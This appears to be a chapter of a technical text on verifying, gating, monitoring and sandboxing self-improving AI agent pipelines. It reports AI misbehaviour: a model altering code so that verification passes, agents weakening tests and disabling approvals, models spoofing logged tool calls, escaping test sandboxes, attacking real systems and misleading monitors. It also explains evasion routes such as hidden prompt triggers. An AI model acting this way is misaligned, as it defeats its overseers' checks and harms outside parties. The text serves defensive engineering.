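Even with a good contract, the proof may apply to the wrong program. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) describes a model that had to add proof hints to an existing program. The program set `b := a+1` before a loop, and the model changed this to `b := a`. The change allowed a simple invariant, *a* ≤ *b* ≤ *n*, whereas the original program needed a more complicated one because *b* could start at *n* + 1. Dafny could then verify the changed program, but the proof did not apply to the original.

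Earlier checkers, which worked on the program's text, didn't reliably catch such changes. The model is supposed to add lines, so a checker can't require an exact text match and has to work out which lines are only proof hints. This is hard to do with text-based rules. DafnyBench used such rules to strip the hints from 782 programs, and 70 of them no longer compiled, in some cases because the rules had removed only part of a hint that ran over several lines.

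DafnyPro uses Dafny's parser to compare the structure of the two programs. It removes the proof hints from the new version and requires everything else to match the original. The change to `b` fails this test regardless of how the model formats the code.

SEVerA uses the structural comparison as its contract for the Dafny tasks. On HumanEvalDafny, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without any guard produced programs that verified 76.8 percent of the time, but only 73.7 percent both verified and left the original intact. A test that checked only verification would have counted the 3.1 percent that verified but changed the original as successes.

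SEVerA's theorem assumes that this comparison is correct. If the comparison tool ignored some kind of statement by mistake, the guard would accept changes to those statements, and the proof would still succeed. An optimizer that understood the tool could look for such a mistake. It might also try to bypass the proof with Dafny's `assume` statement or special attributes that make the verifier accept claims without proving them. SEVerA's restricted grammar for pipelines includes none of these, but owners who allow more of the language need to block them explicitly.

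### The program that actually runs

Dafny proves facts about Dafny code, but SEVerA translates the verified pipeline into Python before running it. Banerjee and colleagues assume that the translation preserves the program's meaning. *Baking for Dafny* (2025) points out that users must trust both Dafny's translator and the target language's tools, and that testing has found bugs in the Dafny toolchain.

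The verifier can be wrong too. Nezamabadi and colleagues note that nobody had proved Dafny's verifier or compiler correct, and that researchers had found errors in both that could undermine a proof. They built a compiler and a component that generates the formulas, and proved both correct for a part of the language that includes loops, arrays and recursive calls. The compiler produced working machine code for 18 example programs. Owners could remove much of this uncertainty for a small pipeline, but not for one that relies on ordinary Python packages.

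Some mismatches come from the library contracts. SEVerA's contract for the square-root function requires the square of the result to equal the input exactly. A computer that rounds its numbers can't meet this requirement for an input of 2. The rounding error is negligible when fitting a formula, but it means that a proof about exact numbers doesn't fully cover the program that runs.

In the refund pipeline, the price of an order can change between the look-up and the payment, for instance after a partial refund, which breaks the assumption that library functions always return the same answer. The proof also covers only the number that `decide_refund` returns, so the owners still need the $50 cap in the payment service itself.

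## Policy checks before a candidate is accepted

The policy gate decides whether a candidate replaces the pipeline that customers use. It combines the results from schemas, static analysis and proofs with the owners' other rules, then accepts the candidate, rejects it or sends it to a person, based on criteria written beforehand.

Let *H*ₜ be the current pipeline, *H*′ the candidate and *G* the gate's answer, which is 1 for acceptance and 0 for anything else. Then

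*H*ₜ₊₁ = *H*′ if *G*(*H*′, *H*ₜ) = 1, and *H*ₜ otherwise.

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey, describe acceptance in the same form. The word "otherwise" matters most here, because the old version stays in place unless the gate gives a clear yes. It stays while a person is still deciding, for example. A gate usually consists of several tests that each return 0 or 1, so that

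*G* = *g*₁ × *g*₂ × … × *g*ₖ,

and a single failed test is enough to keep the old version.

### What the gate compares and what people decide

To compare two versions, the gate needs a description of both in the same terms. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, propose a standard record for this purpose. Its required fields include the models, tools, memory, sandbox and permissions, along with lists of what may and may not change. Software can compare two such records field by field. For the support pipeline, the owners might write these rules:

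| The gate compares | Passes | Goes to a person | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | the same tools or fewer | an existing tool used for a new purpose | a new tool |
| Models | the two approved models | the cheaper model in a step that affects refunds | any other model |
| Refund permission | a step's limit stays the same or falls | a higher limit, up to $50 | a limit above $50 |
| Spending | no increase in average cost | a higher cost within six model calls | more than six model calls |
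| Data access | the same fields of the order record | a new field, such as the home address | anything stored for later requests |

The gate should derive these facts from the candidate's files. Some optimizers also submit a summary of what they changed and why. The summary helps a reviewer, but a gate that relied on it would miss any change the optimizer left out.

The third column lists changes that the rules allow but that need judgment or are hard to undo. Wei and colleagues recommend that qualified professionals authorize consequential changes to pipelines in clinics and public services, because restoring the old software doesn't undo harm such as a missed treatment. They also recommend giving each component the least access it needs, for a limited time, and never treating the ability to create a capability as authority to use it. For example, if an optimizer wrote a tool that issues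 vouchers, the tool would start with no access to the shop's accounts. Owners should keep the third column short, because people who must approve every reworded prompt will probably stop reading the changes carefully.

The policy gate checks a candidate before any customer has written to it, so it can't examine the amount or recipient of a future refund. The owners therefore need a second check that monitors the pipeline as it runs. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that software should authorize each tool call when it happens, since a valid credential doesn't show that the action is within the task a person delegated.

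### What a monitor can and cannot enforce

Such a check has a mathematical limit. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) describes exactly which policies software can enforce by watching a program's steps and stopping it before a forbidden one. As Basin and colleagues (2012) summarize the result, such a monitor can enforce only safety properties.

A policy is a safety property if every violation happens at some definite point, after which nothing can repair it. In symbols, let *P* be the set of runs that comply with the policy. Then *P* is a safety property if

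*σ* ∉ *P* ⇒ some finite beginning *τ* of *σ* has no continuation in *P*.

"Never propose a refund before looking up the order" is a safety property. The monitor needs to track only whether a look-up has happened. If the pipeline tries to propose a refund first, the monitor blocks it.

A monitor that can only stop the pipeline can't enforce the rule "Every customer with a damaged parcel eventually gets a correct answer." However long a customer has waited, the answer could still arrive, so the monitor can never detect that the rule has been broken. Stopping the pipeline would also guarantee that no answer came. A 24-hour deadline makes a failure detectable, but stopping the pipeline still wouldn't get the customer an answer on time. A more powerful monitor that can add its own actions could send a standard reply just before the deadline, though that reply might not be helpful.

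Some rules can't be checked from a single run. For example, the owners forbid memory between requests, but to tell whether an earlier customer's message influenced a later reply, they would have to know what the reply would have been without that message. A monitor can only enforce a stricter rule instead, such as the data-flow rule that bans model-written text from records that later requests use.

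*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) applies this theory to gates that allow or block an AI agent's tool calls before they run. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), current runtime monitors offer the best combination of ease of use and measured safety gains, but they guarantee safety for only one or a few steps. No system it covers reliably extends safety from individual actions to the completion of whole tasks at scale.

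The same reasoning applies to the policy gate if we treat the series of accepted versions as a run. The gate can ensure that no accepted version uses a third model, but not that the versions eventually improve, because rejecting bad candidates doesn't make the optimizer propose good ones. Schneider's monitors may also use the whole history, so a gate could reject an edit that is acceptable alone but dangerous after an earlier one. The owners would first have to know which combinations are dangerous.

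### Two refund edits

Suppose the current support pipeline has one refund step with a $20 limit, and the owners allow at most $50 in refunds per request. The optimizer proposes two edits, a week apart.

Edit A raises the limit from $20 to $50 because customers with expensive damaged items keep complaining. The gate sends the edit to a person, who approves it because $50 is within the rule.

Edit B adds a second refund step, with a limit of $20, for customers who report two damaged items. The gate accepts the edit automatically because it adds no tool and its limit is no higher than the original pipeline's.

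| | Without edit B | With edit B |
|---|---|---|
| Without edit A | $20 | $40 |
| With edit A | $50 | $70 |

Only the pipeline with both edits can break the rule. The schema allows this pipeline because each refund step is within $50 and the schema doesn't limit the number of refund steps. The cap in the payment service doesn't prevent the violation if it applies to each payment separately, because payments of $50 and $20 both pass.

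A gate that ran the whole candidate on test requests might also miss the problem. Edit A is already in place when edit B arrives, so the tests do run both edits together. But the violation appears only if a test customer reports two damaged items whose refunds total more than $50, so the candidate passes if every test involves only one damaged item.

This problem is easy to fix once someone has noticed it. The gate can add up the limits of all refund steps and reject any total above $50, and the payment service can count refunds per request. Surapani and colleagues identify limits on combined actions as one of the main unsolved problems in authorizing agents, since most systems judge each action alone. Owners can write such a limit for money because the amounts can be added up, but it is harder to predict which prompt will combine badly with which tool.

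### The study of compositional failures

In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for such combinations among edits that optimizers produced without any attempt to cause harm. They used published methods to generate changes to a pipeline's memory, prompts, skills and tools, and ran them all in one pipeline built on Qwen3-32B, an open model.

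For each user request and pair of edits to different components, they ran four versions of the pipeline:

- 00, with neither edit
- 10, with only the first
- 01, with only the second
- 11, with both

A pair of edits was eligible only if version 00 was safe and versions 10 and 01 were both safe and still useful for the task. Zhang and colleagues counted a compositional failure when version 11 broke a safety rule. They also required evidence from the execution, such as the tool calls and their arguments, that the two edits together caused the violation. Without this evidence, an unsafe result in version 11 could be due to chance, because a model's behavior varies between runs.

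| Benchmark | Combinations tried | Eligible | Failures | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, banking tasks | 600 | 157 | 22 | 14.0 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 | 18.2 |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 | 1.5 |

The 43 failures show that the problem occurs without an adversary, but the rates are weak evidence of how common it is in real systems. The 60 AgentDojo requests were variants of one refund calculation task, and every AgentDojo combination included the same evolved tool, so many of the 22 failures may have the same cause. The Agent-SafetyBench rate comes from only 11 eligible combinations. Zhang and colleagues say they did not set out to estimate prevalence.

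Testing every pair of edits wouldn't be enough, because three edits can fail together even when every pair passes. The researchers also tried sets of three edits and ran all eight versions of each. A set was eligible only if the original, all three single edits and all three pairs were safe and useful. The version with all three edits failed in 15 of 138 eligible sets on AgentDojo and 3 of 578 on Agent Security Bench.

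The cost of testing everything grows quickly. If a pipeline has three kinds of component and *n* stored items of each kind, the number of combinations that draw on at least two kinds is

3*n*² + *n*³.

A set of 20 prompts or skills, 20 memories and 20 tools has 9,200 combinations, and one new tool adds another 440. Each combination would need testing on enough requests to reveal a problem.

### Checking combinations as they occur

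Zhang and colleagues check a combination only when the pipeline is about to act on it. Their monitor keeps a map of which components might interact. After each edit, software proposes new interactions from nearby parts of the map, and a small language model discards the implausible ones. As the pipeline runs, the monitor records which components have become active. Once every member of a listed combination is active in the same decision, a safety checker examines the next action and can block it.

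| Method | AgentDojo failures (of 157) | Agent-SafetyBench (of 11) | Agent Security Bench (of 1,243) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 22 | 2 | 19 |
| Re-testing the whole pipeline after each edit (SHE) | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Testing only the behavior an edit affects (HarnessLens) | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Checking every action | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The interaction monitor | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The monitor reduced the remaining failures to at most 1.27 percent of eligible combinations. It called the safety checker for 20 to 34 percent of actions and added 20 to 33 seconds per task. Checking every action added 81 to 140 seconds, and the pipeline completed about as many tasks with either method.

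SHE tests the complete candidate, with all its edits together, but it still let through more than a quarter of the failures on AgentDojo. A test before acceptance reveals only the interactions that its requests trigger.

The monitor's low failure rate depends on a good safety checker, and here the checker used the same criteria that the benchmarks use to define a violation. A team adopting the monitor would have to write its own checker. The map could also fail if the optimizer tries to evade it. A language model decides which interactions are plausible, so two edits worded to look unrelated might never appear on the map. The experiment didn't test this because none of its edits came from an attacker.

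### Many accepted edits and a falling score

Edits can also do damage by piling up, even when no particular pair is to blame. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, studied agents that write new rules into their own instructions after a failure. A gate outside the agent's reach decides which rules it may keep. Where possible, the gate replays up to three earlier failures and up to two earlier successes with the new rule in force. If Δⱼ(*s*ᵢ) is the change in score *j* on case *s*ᵢ, and *t* is the score the rule was meant to improve, the gate keeps the rule when

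Δₜ(*s*ᵢ) ≥ 0.05 for at least one failed case, and Δⱼ(*s*ᵢ) > −0.05 for every case and every score.

Without the second condition, the gate would have accepted 211 of the 383 rules it rejected after a replay. Those 211 rules fixed the failure they were written for but damaged something that used to work. The true number of harmful rules was probably higher, since two protected cases can't represent everything the agent does.

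Rules that passed this test could still do harm as a group. With the model GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld, a set of tasks that involve everyday apps, the agent's average number of active rules grew from 13 in the first quarter of the run to 70 in the last. Over the same period, its score went from 0.017 above that of an agent without the system to 0.016 below it, on a scale of 0 to 1. This small decline was the only statistically significant one among the five setups for which the researchers give such detail. A second check, which re-tests the whole set of rules, didn't prevent it. That check looks for a drop of at least 0.05 on a stored case, but this loss was spread thinly over many tasks, most of which were not stored. If the long list of rules was itself distracting the model, replaying an old case may not have reproduced the distraction.

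In *HarnessX* (2026), language models propose edits and comment on them, but only fixed software checks can accept one. These checks first confirm that the edit's list of changes is complete and that the configuration is in standard form. They then run any build tests and finally reject the candidate if it fails a task that an earlier version solved.

On a benchmark of customer service for a telecom company, five of the optimizer's edits in a row passed the gate, each adding a reminder to the pipeline. The score rose from 89.5 to 100 percent, then fell to 94.7 as the later reminders began to conflict. The model that reviews proposals flagged that all five edits were of the same type, but it approved a sixth because the gate had recorded no regressions. The sixth reminder also passed the gate, and the score fell 14 points to 80.7 percent. Two rounds later, the optimizer replaced the reminders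 with a different design, and the pipeline recovered.

None of the edits, including the sixth, broke the gate's rule. The rule counted a task as solved if at least one of two attempts succeeded, so a task with success rate *p* has a 1 − (1 − *p*)² chance of counting as solved. When *p* falls from 90 to 70 percent, that chance falls only from 99 to 91 percent. Many tasks can therefore become less reliable before the gate counts any as failed.

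More attempts per task would make the gate more sensitive, and later acceptance tests can use statistics to separate a real decline from noise. HarnessX can also keep several variants of the pipeline and send each task to the one that has done best on similar tasks, so an edit affects only its own variant. On GAIA's multi-step questions, the single pipeline peaked at 73.8 percent and had fallen to 49.5 percent by the end of 15 rounds, while the system with variants finished at 87.4 percent. These scores come from the same tasks the optimizer worked on, so they may overstate how well both versions perform. With variants, however, the owners of a support pipeline have more designs to inspect.

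### Gradual widening of permissions

The telecom pipeline got worse by accident, in small steps. Permissions can expand in the same way. Gertler and colleagues describe an agent that first edits a test so that it accepts incomplete work, then gives a new tool write access, and finally turns off the approval step for that tool. A reviewer might consider each change minor on its own, but together they remove most of the control over the agent. Gertler and colleagues call this pattern "progressive envelope degradation".

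A gate that compares each candidate only with its predecessor is poorly placed to notice. Suppose it accepts any version that costs at most 10 percent more to run than the last one. After 12 accepted versions, a pipeline that cost $1,000 a month could cost $1,000 × 1.1¹² ≈ $3,138, with every step inside the rule. Wei and colleagues show the same thing for performance. If *R*(*H*) is a pipeline's expected loss on some earlier group of tasks, and the gate lets version *u* be worse than version *u* − 1 by up to *ε*ᵤ, the only guarantee after *k* versions is

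*R*(*H*ₖ) − *R*(*H*₀) ≤ *ε*₁ + *ε*₂ + … + *ε*ₖ.

An allowance of 2 percentage points per version permits a loss of 20 points after ten.

The standard reply is to compare every candidate with the original as well. If *H*₀ is the version that people reviewed in full, the gate could require

permissions(*H*′) ⊆ permissions(*H*₀) and cost(*H*′) ≤ 1.1 × cost(*H*₀).

The number of steps then makes no difference, because the allowance no longer resets with each version. Comparing a candidate with the previous version is still useful because it shows which edit caused a change.

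Comparing a candidate with the original pipeline works better for permissions and costs than for designs. After 30 rounds of optimization, almost every prompt will have changed, and listing every difference would be of little help to a reviewer. The comparison should instead cover what the pipeline can do, such as which tools it can call and how much it can refund. It must also include totals, because otherwise edits A and B would pass again.

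When people approve an expansion, the approved version becomes the new *H*₀, so a series of reasonable approvals can widen the permissions just as a series of small edits can. Owners can reduce this risk by showing the reviewer every permission added since the first version, next to the one under discussion. Time limits also help, because a permission that expires has to be justified again.

All of these comparisons need an accurate record of what changed. A system that writes its own record could turn off an approval and leave that change out. Gertler and colleagues recommend a log that the agent can add to but never edit, kept where the agent can't write directly and regularly compared with the configuration in force. Even a protected log can be wrong if the software records what the agent reports instead of what happens, and they cite a recent case to show this. In July 2026, OpenAI's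 models got past isolation controls during internal cybersecurity evaluations. An independent investigation found that agents had shared methods for spoofing tool calls, so that the recorded command differed from the one that ran. About 7 percent of the transcripts examined contained spoofed passages, all on a small scale.

### Running the version that was approved

Even a perfect policy check doesn't help if the deployed pipeline differs from the version that passed. An engineer may fix a prompt by hand, a package may update itself, or an outside tool may change after the owners have vetted it. An optimizer with access to the deployed files could also replace them with an unchecked version.

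Owners can detect such changes with a hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. Changing a single character produces a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share one under a modern standard such as SHA-256. When the gate accepts a candidate, it stores a manifest, which lists each component *c* with its hash *h*. Before the pipeline starts, a program on the trusted side computes the hashes again and allows the run only if

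*h*(approved[*c*]) = *h*(running[*c*]) for every component *c*.

Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, tested whether owners could get the same protection by examining a pipeline's outputs. They altered one of six components at a time, including the model, system prompt and tools, and ran the original and altered versions on 120 artificial tasks. They repeated this three times for each of three pairs of models, which gave 7,560 scored examples.

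| Method | Accepted, unaltered pipeline (%) | Accepted, altered pipelines (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed scoring rules | 97.6 | 88.6 |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 99.9 | 89.3 |
| GPT-5-nano as judge | 99.7 | 94.1 |
| Comparison of hashes | 100 | 0 |

The strongest judge accepted the largest number of altered pipelines. The judges were rating the quality of the answers, and most of the alterations left the answers correct. Asking directly about tampering didn't help. When Su and colleagues told GPT-5-nano to flag outputs that seemed to come from an altered system, it flagged 54.0 percent of the outputs from the unaltered pipeline and 52.6 percent of those from the pipeline with the altered prompt. Both judges are small models, and a current model might do better on changes that leave some trace in the outputs.

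A judge that tests only a pipeline's outputs cannot detect a change that doesn't affect the outputs it sees. Let *ε* be the average difference between the original and altered pipelines' outputs on the kind of request used for testing, where 0 means identical and 1 means completely different. Su and colleagues prove that a test on *N* requests can beat guessing by at most *Nε*. If the altered pipeline behaves differently on one request in 10,000, then 100 test requests give an advantage over guessing of at most one percentage point. If it behaves differently only on requests that never appear in the tests, *ε* is 0 and no number of tests will reveal the change.

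In one constructed example, a hidden instruction added to the prompt took effect only when a certain word appeared. On the ordinary tasks, the altered pipeline made the same decisions as the original. On 58 requests that contained the word, it produced harmful output 81 percent of the time with Qwen2.5-7B, 48 percent with Llama-3.1-8B, and 100 percent with the larger Qwen2.5-14B, which seems to have followed the hidden instruction more reliably. The hash comparison caught the change every time because the prompt file was different.

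Comparing hashes detects changes only to what the manifest lists. Su and colleagues' manifest left out the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and the chat template, which formats the text the model receives. Changing the temperature altered a third of the outputs, and adding an instruction to the template altered more than three quarters, yet all the hashes matched. When the researchers moved the hidden instruction into the template, neither the output tests nor the hash comparison caught it, and 86 percent of the triggered requests led to harm. The shop's manifest should therefore include the final text that each model receives and every setting that affects the model's output. If the shop reaches its models through another company's service, it can hash only the model's name, and the company may change the model without changing the name.

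The comparison also failed after harmless changes, such as a reworded prompt or a minor package update, even though every decision stayed the same. This is usually acceptable for a deployed pipeline, because any change should go back through the gate.

A matching hash shows that the shop is running the approved version, but not whether that version is safe. If the hidden instruction, edit A, or edit B had been in the candidate when the gate accepted it, the hashes would match on every run. Once the gate has accepted the pipeline that can refund $70, the hash comparison will keep that pipeline in place.

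## Running candidates in a sandbox

A hash comparison confirms which pipeline is running, but the owners learn what a pipeline does mainly by running it. A new candidate may loop forever, delete files or call the real payment service, so they run it in a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach and how much it can use. For one test request to the support pipeline, the limits might look like this:

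| Resource | Limit | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Files | the candidate's own code and an empty temporary folder | reading the shop's passwords or other customers' data |
| Network | one address, on the trusted side | sending data anywhere else |
| Processes | 10 at a time | a program that keeps starting copies of itself |
| Time | 60 seconds | an endless loop |
| Memory | 1 gigabyte | a crash of the whole machine |
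| Money | six model calls, 12 cents | a runaway bill |

*MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) describes a pipeline optimizer with similar limits. Its sandbox allows 30 seconds per call, 300 seconds in total, 200 model calls and 100,000 tokens. It also removes almost all environment variables, which often hold passwords and access keys. Candidates must also pass a static check against a list of forbidden constructs, but such a list can't catch every unsafe program in Python. For math tasks the check even permits `eval`, so the sandbox has to contain whatever a candidate runs that way.

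### What each kind of isolation trusts

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls every program's access to files, memory and the network. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) classifies sandboxes by whether the program shares the host's kernel, has its own kernel, or runs inside a language runtime.

| Isolation | How it works | What the owners have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | the kernel refuses certain files, addresses and operations | the host kernel and any supervising program |
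| Container | the program gets its own view of files, processes and network | the host kernel and the container software |
| Virtual machine | the program runs on a separate kernel | the software that runs the virtual machine, and the hardware |
| WebAssembly | the program gets one block of memory and only the functions its host provides | the runtime and those functions |

Containers are popular because they are convenient, but *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) warns that a program can escape from one by exploiting a single kernel vulnerability. It recommends stronger isolation for model-written code, such as a lightweight virtual machine or gVisor, which runs a second kernel as an ordinary program between the container and the host's kernel. A program that takes over the kernel of its virtual machine still has to break out of the machine to reach the host.

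*Type-Checked Compliance* (2026), a design for financial AI systems, calls WebAssembly's isolation "bulletproof", which is too strong. The runtime can have bugs, and a host removes most of the protection if it provides a function for opening any file.

The need for speed can be a reason to accept weaker isolation. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a process sandbox that starts in about 6 milliseconds, compared with about 100 for Firecracker, a lightweight virtual machine, and 300 for a Docker container. Wang and Zheng assume that the kernel has no exploitable flaws, and they note that their memory limits suit accidental overuse better than a deliberate attack. Their sandbox is meant for developers' machines, where a coding agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. In a pipeline test, model calls usually take seconds, so the owners can start a virtual machine for every request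 without adding much delay.

### The optimizer's session and the candidate

Both the optimizer and the candidate need to be confined. The optimizer works in its own session, often with a command line, and the evaluator usually runs the candidate elsewhere, with different permissions.

If the evaluator runs each candidate as an ordinary program on the machine that stores the held-out tasks, the optimizer can write a candidate that copies those tasks into the trace, even if the owners have blocked the optimizer itself from opening them. VeRO's file rules, for example, apply to the optimizer's own file operations, so whoever runs the evaluator has to restrict the candidate separately.

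Sandboxing only the candidate doesn't restrict code that the optimizer runs itself. In one VeRO run, Ursekar and colleagues found that the optimizer had written two trace-analysis scripts that the pipeline never called. Scripts like these run in the optimizer's session, outside the candidate's sandbox. That session may have no sandbox of its own. In an informal survey of 68 people who used coding agents, Prasakis found that fewer than 40 percent ran them in a sandbox.

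Separate folders aren't enough either. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) gave each of several parallel optimizers its own Git worktree, a separate working copy of the code. Worktrees stop the optimizers from accidentally overwriting one another's files, but Git doesn't control which files a program opens, so a program with the right permissions could still read another optimizer's folder or the evaluator's.

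The evaluator needs protection from both programs, which is easier if the candidate and the scoring code run in separate processes.

### Lampson's confinement problem

A candidate can leak information without escaping its sandbox. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The customer wants the program to do its job without passing the data to the program's owner.

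Lampson listed ways the program could still leak the data. It could store the data until its owner next called it, write a file, or send a message. It could also encode the data in its bill, which the owner has to receive. Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel. Covert channels are side effects that nobody intended for communication. For example, the program could alternate between heavy and light use of the computer, and another program could read the pattern from changes in the computer's speed.

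In an optimizer's loop, the shop is the customer, the candidate is the program, and the optimizer is the owner waiting for results. Suppose the tests use real customer messages that the optimizer may not read. The candidate has to return a refund amount, which is a whole number from 0 to 50, so each amount can carry

log₂ 51 ≈ 5.7 bits.

If the optimizer sees the amounts for 1,000 requests, the candidate can use them to pass it about 5,700 bits, or roughly 700 characters of text. The candidate can pass far more through the drafted replies, for example by copying a customer's address into one. Repeated scores can also reveal information, though usually more slowly.

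Under Lampson's rules, a confined program must keep no memory from one call to the next, and it may call another program only if the customer trusts that program or confines it too. The customer must also determine what goes into every remaining channel, a rule Lampson called masking. For instance, the customer could work out the bill from a published price list, so that the program can't encode anything in the bill.

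A new sandbox for each request satisfies the memory rule, as long as the services it connects to store nothing either. For masking, the shop could give the optimizer only an average score and withhold the replies, traces and exact running times. This would hurt the search, because optimizers learn a lot from traces. The shop would do better to invent the customers in the search tasks, let the optimizer read everything about them, and keep real messages for a final test whose details the optimizer never sees.

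### Testing a program that has to call models

Lampson's simplest rule, total isolation, forbids a confined program from calling any other program. He considered it impractical even in 1973, and it is impossible for an AI pipeline, whose behavior comes largely from the models it calls. A test with a mock model, as in *MoMHa* and Xu's experiment, can show that the code runs, but not that the pipeline sorts requests correctly or writes good replies.

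The candidate therefore needs a connection to a real model, and limiting that connection by address alone is hard. Wang and Zheng point out that an approved address may also lead to services the owners never approved. They recommend rules for individual web requests. A proxy, a program that receives the candidate's requests and forwards only the permitted ones, can enforce these rules.

For the support pipeline, a proxy on the trusted side could handle each model call in four steps:

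1. It receives the call, which contains no access key.
2. It checks that the call names one of the two approved models, and rejects any option that would make the provider's service search the web or run code.
3. It checks the number of calls and the money left for this request.
4. It adds the key, forwards the call, records the answer and returns it.

A candidate can evade the search for forbidden names by assembling `giant` from fragments. But it has to send the proxy the complete name to get an answer, and the proxy compares that name with the approved list.

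A spending cap needs some care when a candidate makes several calls at once. If the proxy counts only finished calls, ten simultaneous calls can all pass when the budget has room for one. It should instead allow a call only if

*s* + *r* + *m* ≤ *C*,

where *s* is the money already spent, *r* is the most that the calls still running could cost, *m* is the most the new call could cost, and *C* is the cap. If no call can cost more than 2 cents, a test on 200 requests with six calls each can cost at most $24. This budget doesn't cover the optimizer's own model calls, which need a separate cap.

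Even with the proxy, every prompt still goes to the model provider, so by Lampson's rule the shop's owners must either trust the provider with the test data or run the model in their own sandbox.

### Recorded and simulated services

Tools pose a different problem because they can change things. Owners can replace them with recordings, which replay a service's earlier answers and make tests cheaper and more repeatable. Ursekar and colleagues report that several of their pipelines used Wikipedia and web search, where a changed page could turn a success into a failure, and they suggest using stored snapshots instead. But a recording only has answers to requests that were made before. Recordings therefore work well for looking up an order but not for calls to the model, because every reworded prompt is a new request.

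A simulated service can answer new requests. For example, the shop could write a fake payment service that accepts refund proposals, records them and returns realistic confirmations. But the tests are only as good as the simulation. If the fake service never times out, the owners won't see that a candidate repeats a refund whenever a confirmation is late. If it checks each refund separately, it will miss the $70 total that edits A and B can produce together.

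Some services still require a credential. The owners can issue one that works only on the test service and expires after a few minutes, so a candidate that copies it into a trace leaks very little.

A test of the refund pipeline must never issue a real refund, so the owners should rely on several independent barriers:

- The sandbox contains no credential for the real payment service.
- Its only network connection leads to the proxy, which forwards refunds to the fake service.
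- The real service rejects the order numbers used in tests.
- The invented customers have email addresses at a domain reserved for testing, so a stray message reaches nobody.

The owners also need to test the barriers. Before each batch, a small program in the same kind of sandbox can try to connect to the real payment service and to an ordinary website. The batch should start only if both attempts fail.

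### Four incidents in misconfigured tests

In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which nobody had made such a check. Its models had broken into real organizations' systems during security tests. In each test, the model was told that it had no internet access and asked to find a piece of secret information in a fictional company's network, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open.

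Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the first report, attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding between the company and its partner. Neither noticed it until July, when Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 old test runs. The review missed the earliest incident, from January, which the company found in August.

The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it was attacking a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it published a malicious package in the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems installed the package. An internal research model decided it was using a replica of the internet, then realized its mistake and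 stopped. When researchers reran it from earlier points, it usually did not stop. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. By September, it thought the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue, and had been reckless in pursuing the task. When researchers gave Mythos 5 clearer signs that the internet was real, its actions barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic conceded that it had relied too much on the model's stated beliefs.

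The model's explanations could also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about half when researchers removed the reasoning.

### What carries over to pipeline tests

Unlike models optimizing a pipeline, the models in these tests were told to attack something, ran without the usual safeguards against hacking, and worked for 10 to 34 hours per run. The results therefore do not show how often a pipeline optimizer would attack an outside system.

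In a later experiment that is closer to an optimizer's work, Anthropic gave its models simulated software, data and machine-learning tasks that they couldn't finish without crossing the sandbox's boundary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross it in 70 percent of runs and Mythos 5 in 59 percent. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, tried in 15 percent and 0 percent. The scenarios were designed to provoke this behavior, so ordinary rates are probably lower. But a pipeline test can become impossible by accident, for instance when the fake payment service crashes, and the optimizer may then look for a way around the problem.

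The configuration lesson carries over more directly. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks its testing partners to do the following:

- By default, allow no outside connection except to the model's own service, and keep the access keys outside the sandbox.
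- Verify this configuration before every evaluation.
- Have the model under test try to escape first, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox.
- Confirm that each task has a solution.
- Monitor runs as they happen, and stop any that leave their permitted scope.

Partners should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the configuration is wrong, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and may encourage the model to conclude that everything it finds is simulated. The support pipeline's owners could make the same mistake by telling the optimizer that no refund in the test is real. They should instead tell it not to issue real refunds and make sure that it is unable to issue them.

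A correctly configured sandbox can also fail. Anthropic's first report notes that the OpenAI models that got past isolation controls in July 2026 exploited a previously unknown vulnerability. Anthropic says careful setup would have prevented the four Claude incidents, but owners who test more capable optimizers also need strong isolation and someone ready to stop a run.

### What a perfect sandbox leaves undecided

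If nothing escapes from the shop's sandbox, a candidate that promises customers $80 is harmless during the test, because the customers don't exist. But if the gate accepts it, real customers will receive the same promise. Lampson distinguished the risk that a program leaks data from the risk that it "may not perform as advertised". He saw no general technical solution to the second short of certifying the program.

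The owners can keep some of the sandbox's limits in deployment. The proxy can keep checking model names and counting calls, and the real payment service can enforce the refund cap. If they remove the proxy after testing, a retry loop that always stopped at six calls may continue until the provider cuts it off. They can't keep every restriction, because the deployed pipeline has to read real orders and answer real people.

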